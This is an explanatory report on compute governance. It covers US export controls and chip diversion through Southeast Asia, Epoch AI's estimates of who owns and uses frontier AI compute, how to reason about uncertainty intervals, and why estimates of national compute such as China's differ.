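# Compute governance questions that public data cannot yet answer

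## What compute governance needs to know and who holds the records

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the chips it runs on. Governments do this when they restrict chip sales to other countries, pay for national supercomputers, or place legal duties on the developers of models trained with a very large amount of computing. All of this requires facts about chips that companies mostly keep private. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament that he had asked the United States for a list of the companies importing advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

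The request followed a new American rule, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarises in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for certain US-related parties. Washington suspects that chips pass through such countries on their way to China. Malaysia has had its own rule on American AI chips since July 2025, but The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) describes it as governing export, transit and transshipment. That rule evidently left the ministry without a list of who was bringing chips into the country.

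### What compute is and why policy acts on chips

Compute means the computing power used to train, test and run AI systems, or the chips that supply it. It is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier for policymakers to govern than the other two. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone who has a dataset or a trained model can copy it. Chips can also be counted, their speeds are known, and a few companies dominate several key steps of their production.

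Malaysia's trouble shows a limit of this argument. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an observer can't tell from the building and its power lines who owns the chips inside or who is renting them. Sastry and colleagues write that people can easily measure, report and verify computing power, which is true for someone with access to the machines but much less true for a ministry without that access.

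Two units recur in the subject. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Engineers rate chips in FLOP per second and training runs in total FLOP. The total for one model is its training compute:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP per second of each chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running time

In an example with invented round figures, 10,000 chips run for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% of their peak speed, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for each chip. Together they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

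Stocks of chips need a different unit because companies own many models of chip with different speeds. The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a stock as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from a research organisation that tracks AI, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds. H100e measures peak capacity, so two companies with equal H100e may get quite different amounts of work from their chips.

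### Three questions, and a decision that hangs on each

Compute governance needs to know who owns frontier compute, who uses it and which country hosts it. Frontier compute means the leading AI chips of the kind that developers use to build and serve the most capable models. The owner and user are often different, and either may be based outside the host country. A government considering paying for a national AI cluster needs to know all three, because its own companies may already rent plenty of computing power abroad, or foreign customers may have taken the capacity at home. The OECD's *Measuring compute capacity*, which draws on 2021 data, warned that many governments were drawing up national AI plans without knowing what compute capacity they had or needed.

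One open question is whether compute thresholds catch the riskiest models. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places duties on a model's developer. Lawmakers must decide whether to rely on such a threshold or add another trigger, such as a test of what the model can do. A dangerous model that falls below the threshold is a false negative. Sastry and colleagues list narrow models that are dangerous but use little compute among the limits of compute governance, along with progress in algorithms, which lets developers get more capability from the same amount of compute. A threshold is a simple filter that spares small developers if false negatives are rare, but it places duties on the wrong developers if they are common.

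The American government keeps having to choose between loosening and tightening chip export controls, so it needs to know how well they work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications for certain chips bound for China and Macau. It caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to US customers for use in the United States, and requires the receiving company to screen out unauthorised remote users. Whether this change was wise depends on how much the controls had been holding back Chinese developers, and on how many controlled chips reach China anyway through diversion, which means sending chips to a buyer or country that the rules do not allow.

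### One chip from designer to user

If an Nvidia-designed chip ends up in a Malaysian data centre, Nvidia may well never deal with the company that uses it. In its accounts for the quarter to 26 April 2026, Nvidia distinguishes direct customers, such as server makers, distributors and some cloud companies, from indirect customers, who buy its products through them. Three direct customers accounted for 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue that quarter. Nvidia did not name them, although the largest spent about $17 billion. In the quarter to 25 October, the corresponding shares were 14%, 11% and 11%, again without names, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Even Nvidia, which has the best view of the market, only estimates its revenue from indirect customers, using purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data.

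A server maker such as Dell or Super Micro builds the chip into a machine with a serial number and sells it to a buyer who states where it will go, but that statement can be false. *Malaysia to tighten controls over Nvidia chip flow on US pressure* (Gao and Hawkins, March 2025) reports that Singapore had charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading both companies about the final users of servers that went on to Malaysia. Serial numbers can also be falsified. TweakTown's *US government asks NVIDIA how its AI GPUs have ended up*, citing The Information, describes customers who copied the numbers of Super Micro servers onto other machines.

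When the server then crosses a border, the shipment produces customs papers. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* reports that Johari wanted shipping manifests and customs declarations to check whether tenants of Malaysian data centres had re-exported chips. If the shipment needed an American licence, BIS also has a file on it, which American law keeps confidential.

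A cloud company installs the server and rents out its computing power, so the owner and the user are different parties. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. The cloud company knows who signed the contract, though a customer may be acting for someone else. The November rule should produce better records of who uses the compute. Exporters must now obtain information on a foreign data centre's checks of its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that BIS expects exporters to keep this information. Nothing in the rule, as described there, would make those records public.

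The building may belong to yet another company, such as a colocation operator, which supplies space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said in remarks carried by The Jakarta Post that these operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Only the end user knows what the chip was used for.

| Step | Who holds the record | What is in it | What the public gets |
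|---|---|---|---|
| Design and first sale | Chip designer | Orders from direct customers, estimates for indirect ones | Revenue totals, shares of unnamed buyers |
| Assembly | Server maker | Serial numbers, buyer, stated final user | Almost nothing |
| Border crossing | Customs, BIS | Manifests and declarations, licence files | Trade totals, few company names |
| Rental | Cloud company | Chips installed, customers, hours rented | Selected deals and earnings remarks |
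| Housing | Data centre operator | Power use, tenants | Often the site and its power, seldom the tenants |
| Use | AI developer | Chips and time spent on each model | What the developer chooses to publish |

### Four reasons why a question stays open

Some of the records that compute governance needs exist but are secret. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, has been under American investigation since 2024 on suspicion of diverting chips to China; it says that it complies with the law. Commerce Department investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company, according to Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?*. The department runs the export controls and still had to ask for these records, so a researcher could hardly expect to get them. A House committee had already made a broader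 request in April 2025, demanding the names of all customers in China and Southeast Asia who had bought more than 499 of Nvidia's AI chips since the start of 2020, with dates, quantities and stated destinations, as Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China* reported. Getting such records requires either a legal power to compel disclosure or a holder willing to share them.

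In other cases nobody has kept a record. Under the November rule, data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until about mid-February 2027 to obtain an American licence, yet Malaysia's trade ministry has no details of its operators' Chinese customers. Tan found this understandable because Malaysia had never required operators to disclose customers, most operators had signed confidentiality agreements, and a colocation operator may not know the final user. Individual tenants know their own clients, but no document lists who uses the chips in Malaysia's data centres, so there is nothing to subpoena. The information would first have to be collected, and Malaysia plans a law for that purpose, though it would cover only chips under American export controls.

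Some public figures don't measure what readers assume they do. Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue rose from 5% in the middle of its 2023 financial year to 18% in its 2025 financial year. Few chips arrived there, so American lawmakers suspected that chips were being diverted to China. Nvidia answered that the figure was based on billing addresses, often those of subsidiaries of American customers. In its accounts for April 2026, Nvidia sorts revenue by the location of direct customers' headquarters and warns that the final customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. On that basis, customers outside the United States made up 22% of revenue, down from 42% a year before. This drop doesn't show that chips moved to America, because an American server maker can ship anywhere. To infer the location of chips from such figures, an analyst needs a second source, such as delivery addresses.

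The hardest thing to establish is why a change happened. Nvidia shipped $4.6 billion of its Hopper data-centre chips to China in the quarter to April 2025 and none in the same quarter of 2026. Those figures don't show how much of the drop was due to American export controls and how much to decisions in Beijing. From February 2026 the American government had licensed small shipments of the H200, a Hopper chip, to particular Chinese customers, but Nvidia still had no revenue from them and did not know whether China would let any in. Sales under the licences were also subject to an American inspection and a 25% tariff. Separating these effects would require an estimate of what Chinese buyers would have bought without the export controls, and no company or ministry has one on file.

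### When an estimate is too uncertain to use

Analysts fill these gaps with estimates, and careful analysts attach a range. A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI builds its intervals by Monte Carlo simulation. It draws a random value for each uncertain input, computes the result, repeats this many times, and reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results. It cautions that a figure without an interval is one it has no probabilistic model for, not one it is sure of.

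For policy purposes, a question is unanswerable when different values within the estimate's 90% interval would support opposite decisions. A wide interval alone does not make an estimate useless. Applying this test requires knowing the decision, the value at which it changes, and the interval.

How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a country's government will build a national cluster if domestic companies have access to fewer than 50,000 H100e. An estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 is enough for it to decide to build, because the whole range is below the threshold. An estimate of 45,000 to 55,000 is narrower but doesn't settle the question, because the threshold falls inside the range. A neighbouring country that would build only below 30,000 could use that same estimate to decide not to build.

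The test also identifies the missing record, which is the document or dataset that would narrow the estimate enough to settle the matter. Suppose analysts estimate that the first country has 90,000 to 100,000 H100e of chips and that domestic companies use 45% to 65% of them. If the two errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, domestic use is about 42,000 to 62,000 H100e, a range that includes values on both sides of the line. If customs files showed that the stock was 95,000, the range would only narrow to about 43,000 to 62,000. If the cloud companies instead disclosed that domestic customers use 60%, the range would narrow to 54,000 to 60,000, and the government could drop the project. The missing record is therefore the cloud companies' customer list.

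A question is "unanswerable" when the evidence does not settle the choice, but one choice may still be better than another. If an interval barely crosses the threshold, a minister who must act today will reasonably go with the likelier side. Comparisons between companies need separate care because, as Epoch AI points out, the errors in their estimates may be correlated. Suppose that Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million chips, and that company A holds 25% to 30% of them and company B 18% to 22%. A then holds between 2.0 and 3.6 million chips, and B between about 1.4 and 2.6 million. These ranges overlap, but A has more chips whatever the total is, because its smallest possible share is larger than B's largest.

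## Estimating which companies own and use frontier compute

Chip designers mostly publish revenue, and few of their customers say how many chips they have. To estimate customers' holdings from designers' revenue, Epoch AI maintains three datasets that build on each other. AI Chip Sales, released in January 2026, estimates how many chips each designer has sold. It put the world's stock at over 15 million H100e, as reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. AI Chip Owners, released in April, divides those chips among the companies that hold them. AI Chip Users, released in September, estimates how much compute five large American developers have available, whoever owns it. Errors in the sales figures carry over into the ownership figures and, through them, into some of the user estimates.

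### From revenue to chips

Every quarter Nvidia reports the revenue of its data-centre business and separates computing hardware from networking. In the financial year to January 2025 the computing part brought in $102.3 billion. Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of such revenue and turns it into chips in three steps:

1. It splits each quarter's revenue among chip models, using what Nvidia's managers told investors. In the quarter to April 2025, for instance, they said that the new Blackwell generation made up nearly 70% of it.
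2. It divides each model's revenue by a price range. Nvidia publishes no price list, so the ranges come from press reports and analysts. They run from $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 sold in 2024 and from $33,000 to $42,000 for the B200, a Blackwell chip.
3. It runs these steps as a Monte Carlo simulation to get the median and the 90% interval.

Estimates of chip sales based on revenue depend heavily on the assumed price per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from the H100 and the closely related H200 outside China. That comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

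A rare disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, allows outsiders to check Epoch AI's estimates of chip shipments. Huang said that through October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. (His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.) Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. The totals are within 3% of each other, but a Blackwell has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the model's estimate of total computing power is roughly 7% below what Nvidia's figures imply.

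The Hopper comparison is a weaker check than it looks because Epoch AI had already raised its Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025, partly in response to Huang's statement, which made a close match likely. The Blackwell comparison is more informative, and there the model's estimate was 15% too low.

Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, take more steps to estimate because Google is their main user and reports no sales of them. Epoch AI starts from Broadcom, the company that gets them manufactured. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in 2025. Custom chips made up about 65% of that, and Google's share of those was roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of its parts plus Broadcom's margin. The newest TPU costs around $5,000 to make, and Google pays around $12,000 for it if Broadcom's margin is about 60%.

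Such reasoning can produce large errors, as it did for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 2.5 million existed, based on the data centres it believed held much of the fleet. In February Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million, a difference of about 700,000 H100 equivalents. Analysts can skip most of this work for Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, because its annual report includes unit sales. It sold 117,436 chips of all types in 2025.

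### From chips to owners

Custom chips are easy to assign to owners, since Google held all the TPUs and Amazon all the Trainiums through 2025. Epoch AI assigns the chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to Chinese buyers. Nvidia's mainstream chips are harder to assign. Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys.

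Financial analysts estimate each company's share of Nvidia's revenue. They put Microsoft at 19% of total revenue through 2024, or about 21% of data-centre revenue. Epoch AI adjusts these figures where they conflict with other evidence. It raised Meta's share for 2025 from 11% to about 13%, because at 11% the share of Meta's capital spending going to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was building rapidly. It also adds 3% to 6% to the chip counts of the biggest buyers, because they pay less per chip. These are reasonable judgements, but the shares have to fit a fixed total, so any chips wrongly credited to one company must be missing from the counts of others.

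CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips, is unusual in disclosing how much compute it has. Its 2025 share prospectus reported 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024, and it has reported its power capacity every quarter since. Epoch AI uses these figures to estimate that CoreWeave had the equivalent of 852,000 H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 811,000 to 866,000. If that estimate is right, the deployed chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in rent during the year, which is close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. The interval for Google's Nvidia chips, for which no such disclosure exists, is much wider, at about 950,000 to 1.6 million.

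Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The exact percentages are uncertain, but the five companies would still own a majority after correcting for any plausible error.

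Much less is known about the category that Epoch AI labels "Other". It contains roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute, or more than 3 million H100e, which is nearly twice what OpenAI uses. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of it. Dozens of small AI cloud companies probably hold the largest part. Businesses, research laboratories and the projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI" also hold some. Foreign governments promote the sovereign AI projects, but companies mostly own them. Sovereign AI projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 and overlap with the small clouds, so adding the groups together would count some compute twice.

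The dataset has the least information about server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. This limits its use for export controls, because Epoch AI believes that most diverted chips pass through these firms. The dataset also gives no locations, so it can't be used to determine how much compute each country has.

### From owners to users

The companies that own the most chips are not necessarily the ones that train the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for the end of 2025, covering research, training and inference, which means running finished models for customers:

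| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Upper end ÷ lower end | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 1.7 | Power capacity that OpenAI published |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.5 | Google's chips and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 2.0 | Power capacity in an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 2.7 | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
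| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1.3 | Company statements on two data centres |

OpenAI's history is the clearest because OpenAI is the only one of the five companies to have published its total capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Converting gigawatts into computing power requires a guess at the mix of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) allows about 1,450 watts for an H100, including its share of the server and other equipment, and about 2,090 watts for a GB200, a Blackwell chip with the computing power of 2.53 H100s. At those rates, 1.9 gigawatts would support 1.3 million H100e if all the chips were H100s, or 2.3 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's overall sales mix, after a delay for installation, and estimates 1.74 million.

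OpenAI's compute can also be estimated from its spending on cloud computing, which was reportedly $16.3 billion in 2025. Dividing the rate of spending at the end of that year by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, which is reassuringly close to the power-based estimate. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. The 2023 figure is rougher still, because the power figure behind it is rounded to 0.2 gigawatts and could be a quarter higher or lower. OpenAI's compute clearly grew very fast, but Epoch AI's estimate of a 17-fold increase over two years is imprecise.

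Google DeepMind's interval is wide because Google doesn't publish how much of its compute the lab gets. Epoch AI begins with the 4.98 million H100e that Google owned, takes 69% of them as installed and running, and then estimates DeepMind's part. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud, without saying whether she meant chips, power or money. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, while much of the other half runs advertising, search and other products. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

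4.98 million × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The first share in the bracket could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%, and the second anywhere from 40% to 81%. DeepMind's share of the total could therefore be a third or two thirds.

The same problem arises with Meta, and there is even less evidence. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, run on the same sort of chips as its AI lab. Epoch AI estimates that the lab has 52% of Meta's working chips, with a range of 33% to 81%. It calls this estimate "vibe-sy" and bases it partly on offhand remarks on a podcast. SpaceXAI's compute is easier to estimate because it used nearly all of its parent company's two large sites near Memphis, and the parent has described both in some detail to investors. Even so, the estimate is 635,000 H100e in the documentation and 615,000 in the launch announcement.

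The estimate of Anthropic's capacity comes from its rival OpenAI, which told investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Press reports of Anthropic's cloud spending, $6.8 billion for the year, suggest a ratio closer to two fifths. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or its chips may be cheaper, since it relies heavily on Trainium. When Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, it reported spending $7.3 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. That supports the press figure but doesn't explain why the two ratios differ.

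These intervals are narrow enough for some decisions. A law that placed duties on every developer with access to more than 500,000 H100e would have covered all five at the end of 2025, because every lower bound is above that threshold. A threshold of 1 million would have covered OpenAI and DeepMind but not SpaceXAI. The estimates are too wide to determine whether it would have covered Anthropic or Meta.

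### Ranking OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's median is 10% above DeepMind's, but the intervals overlap almost entirely. To turn this into a probability, assume that each estimate is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the two errors are independent. The spread of each logarithm follows from the interval, whose ends lie 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the centre:

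- OpenAI: ln(2.19 ÷ 1.25) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.17
- DeepMind: ln(2.55 ÷ 1.01) ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.28
- Spread of the difference: √(0.17² + 0.28²) ≈ 0.33
- Gap between the medians: ln(1.74 ÷ 1.58) ≈ 0.10

The gap is about 0.29 standard deviations, which gives OpenAI a 62% chance of having had more compute. Even "about 60%" overstates the precision. OpenAI's interval stretches further below the median than above it, because Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that the published power figures include cooling and other building loads. A lognormal curve fitted only to the ends of the two intervals, ignoring the medians, would put OpenAI's chance at 54%.

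The two estimates are not independent if the same mistake affects both, and both models depend on how long chips take to go from sale to operation. If the delay were longer than Epoch AI assumes, DeepMind would have fewer working chips and OpenAI would have fewer of the fast new ones. With a correlation of 0.5, OpenAI's chance rises only to 65%, so assuming independence makes little difference for this pair.

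The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic depends more on how the errors in their estimates are related. If the errors are independent, the figures give OpenAI a 92% chance of having been ahead. But both power figures come from OpenAI, and if it counted building loads in one, it probably did so in the other. A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance to 97%, which is closer to Epoch AI's judgement that Anthropic was "almost certainly" well behind. Errors can also run in opposite directions. Google rents chips to Anthropic, so an analyst who wrongly counts some of those chips as DeepMind's will overestimate DeepMind's total and underestimate Anthropic's.

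The definition of use affects the top of the ranking more than any of this. DeepMind's figure includes the compute Google Cloud uses to run Gemini models for businesses. OpenAI's figure probably excludes the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including it could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%, and an increase that large would raise OpenAI's chance of leading from 62% to 83%. Excluding it is defensible because OpenAI can't switch Microsoft's machines to research, but this makes the comparison with DeepMind uneven.

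### How the estimates go wrong

Delays between sale and use affect the world total as well as the ranking. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers to its first customer, often a server maker, and the chips may then spend months in assembly, transit or storage. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were working by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the 16 million. With a two-quarter delay, their share would be closer to half, even after allowing for fewer working chips at Google and Meta.

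The delay also varies. CoreWeave needed about three months to install its hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Overheating racks delayed many early GB200 systems for months after cloud companies received them.

Ownership is more complicated than a dataset with one name per chip can show. Epoch AI credits SpaceXAI with all of Colossus 2, one of the Memphis sites, although outside investors own part of it. At the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, Oracle reportedly buys the chips, Crusoe and Blue Owl own at least part of the site, and OpenAI uses the computing power. Epoch AI assigns ownership informally and warns against using its figures for financial analysis. A regulator would need to be equally careful in deciding which company should receive an inspection order.

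These arrangements also change quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, from SpaceXAI's parent, so the ranking for December 2025 was out of date within months. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports from the company's share filing that Anthropic is also moving towards running its own facilities, though for now it still mainly rents. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) compares the $482 million Anthropic spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 with its $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started.

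Because H100e measures only peak speed, differences in memory, networking and software could also change the ranking. DeepMind largely uses TPUs, while OpenAI largely uses Nvidia chips. At the median estimates, DeepMind would have had more useful compute than OpenAI if it got just over 10% more out of each H100e. Epoch AI (2026) uses rated speeds, and its intervals don't cover differences in real performance. Even the rated speed is uncertain for some Chinese chips. Published figures for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

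On 15 April 2026 Epoch AI (2026) announced that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 1 million H100e, or 5%. The mistake also lowered the big owners' estimated share. An Epoch AI newsletter post had put the five largest owners at "about two-thirds" of the world's compute, and adding a spurious million to a total of 20 million would lower their share from 71% to about 68%. The 90% intervals don't account for bookkeeping errors like this one, because the simulation varies the inputs but not the structure of the calculation. Epoch AI publishes its code and a log of changes, so readers can at least see what it corrected.

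### The records that would settle the ranking

Most of the uncertainty about DeepMind's compute comes from how Google divides its chips. On a logarithmic scale, that split contributes roughly 63% of the variance in Epoch AI's estimate, the installation delay 25%, and the number of chips Google owns only 12%, so better sales data would help very little. The chance that OpenAI led would rise to about 95% if Google disclosed that DeepMind had a third of its working chips, and would fall below 15% if it disclosed two thirds. But if the disclosed share were close to Epoch AI's guess of 46%, OpenAI's chance would still be only about two in three.

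Google's count, by chip model, of the chips running for DeepMind on 31 December 2025 would be a better record. It would remove nearly all the uncertainty about DeepMind's total, but not the uncertainty about OpenAI's. On the lognormal assumption, there is about a two-in-three chance that DeepMind's true figure lies inside OpenAI's interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. In that case, it could still be unclear which company had more, and the same count would be needed for OpenAI. Its main suppliers, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, know which chips they had assigned to it. Microsoft would also have to state how many more were running OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, so that such work could be counted in both totals or in neither.

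Going public doesn't force companies to publish these counts. Anthropic's filing names the types of chip the company uses but doesn't give their proportions or the company's capacity in gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The public version also redacts the total of its future compute commitments, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

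## Estimating how much compute each country has

A country's compute can mean the chips located there, the chips its companies own, or the chips its companies use. The American cloud company Oracle has a data centre in Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, according to *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. If Oracle owns the chips, they count towards Indonesia's total by location, America's by ownership and China's by use.

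Estimates for the United States also differ. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an online post using Epoch AI's data on chip owners, attributes about 16 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 80%, to American cloud companies. The two figures don't cover exactly the same chips and dates, but it makes sense that the share owned by American companies is higher than the share located in the country, because these companies run many data centres abroad.

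The Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba applied for US licences to put 1.12 million H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The US Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without acting on them. If it had approved them, China's compute would have grown when measured by who owns the chips or by who uses them, but not when measured by where they are.

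Which total a government needs depends on what it wants to do. An inspector or an electricity planner needs to know where the chips are, but debates over export controls are mostly about who uses them. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) calls it inconsistent to restrict chip sales while letting the same customers use the chips remotely.

None of these totals measures how much compute a government controls. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) link companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but link Swiss territory to only one. They link Vietnamese companies to one position and Vietnamese territory to four. They caution that neither kind of link establishes government control. A data centre's operator may come from yet another country. The operator's home country matters because some researchers want operators to enforce government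 rules on AI companies. For this reason, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compared operators' home countries with host countries for 775 data centre projects outside the United States.

### Why estimates for China run from 5% to 14%

Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's owner data, which exclude smuggled chips. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, released in October 2026, puts about 10% in China, including chips made there. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written by Aqib Zakaria in spring 2026, also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Zakaria estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents and calls this about an eighth of the world's 20 million, but 2.8 million is 14% of that, or about a seventh.

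Most of the differences come from what each figure includes. Zakaria's components can be added up one at a time:

| Chips included | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips | 1,364,000 | 7% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | 1,816,000 | 9% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips and chips rented abroad | 2,842,000 | 14% |

Excluding smuggled and rented chips, Zakaria's total is fairly close to Epoch AI's 5%. He counts more Chinese chip designers than Epoch AI does, which may explain part of the remaining gap. The nine besides Huawei add about 204,000 H100e, or one percentage point.

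Adding smuggled chips brings the share to 9%, close to the 10% from customs records, as one would expect if Chinese customs officers record many of the smuggled servers when they arrive. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is 660,000 H100e, higher than Zakaria's 452,000, and using it would add another percentage point. Epoch AI counts only chips physically moved into China, so adding rented chips to its figure would not count any chips twice.

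Estimates of a country's share also need figures from the same date, because the world's stock is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's compute at 4.6 million H100e later in 2026. Dividing that by the December 2025 world total of 20 million would give 23%, which is too high because the world total had grown in the meantime.

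### Customs records

Customs data are attractive because nearly every country publishes them. In principle the calculation is simple:

chips that stay in a country = imports + domestic production − exports

Customs codes don't separate AI chips from other electronics, and countries share a common list of codes only down to six digits. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231 as a stand-in for AI chips, but that code covers processors and controllers of every kind. World imports under it were $304 billion in 2023, about three times Nvidia's revenue from data-centre computing hardware in the year to January 2025, when AI sales were much larger than in 2023. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) gives a ten-digit code for graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips. Not all countries report at that level of detail, so its analysis uses the six-digit code 847330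 instead, which covers computer parts in general.

The same chip can also be recorded under different codes. It may cross one border as a bare processor, a second on a circuit board and a third inside a server. Adding up all the imports would count it three times, while counting only processors would miss it once it is on a board. World Trade Atlas, a site that charts these flows, warns that its "AI-related" group of codes is an editorial choice that includes memory and ordinary computers. Its data also include Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, only as part of a larger aggregate.

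Where customs offices publish quantities as well as values, an analyst can look for AI servers by picking out shipments with a very high value per machine. At the H100 prices given earlier, the chips alone in an eight-chip server cost at least $200,000, far more than an ordinary office server. This method fails when the sender lies about the contents or the value.

Two countries may also record the same trade differently. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*). Smuggling would produce such a gap, but ordinary bookkeeping can too. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries usually record where they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and shipped through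 Singapore may therefore be counted by China as an import from Malaysia, but not by Malaysia as an export to China.

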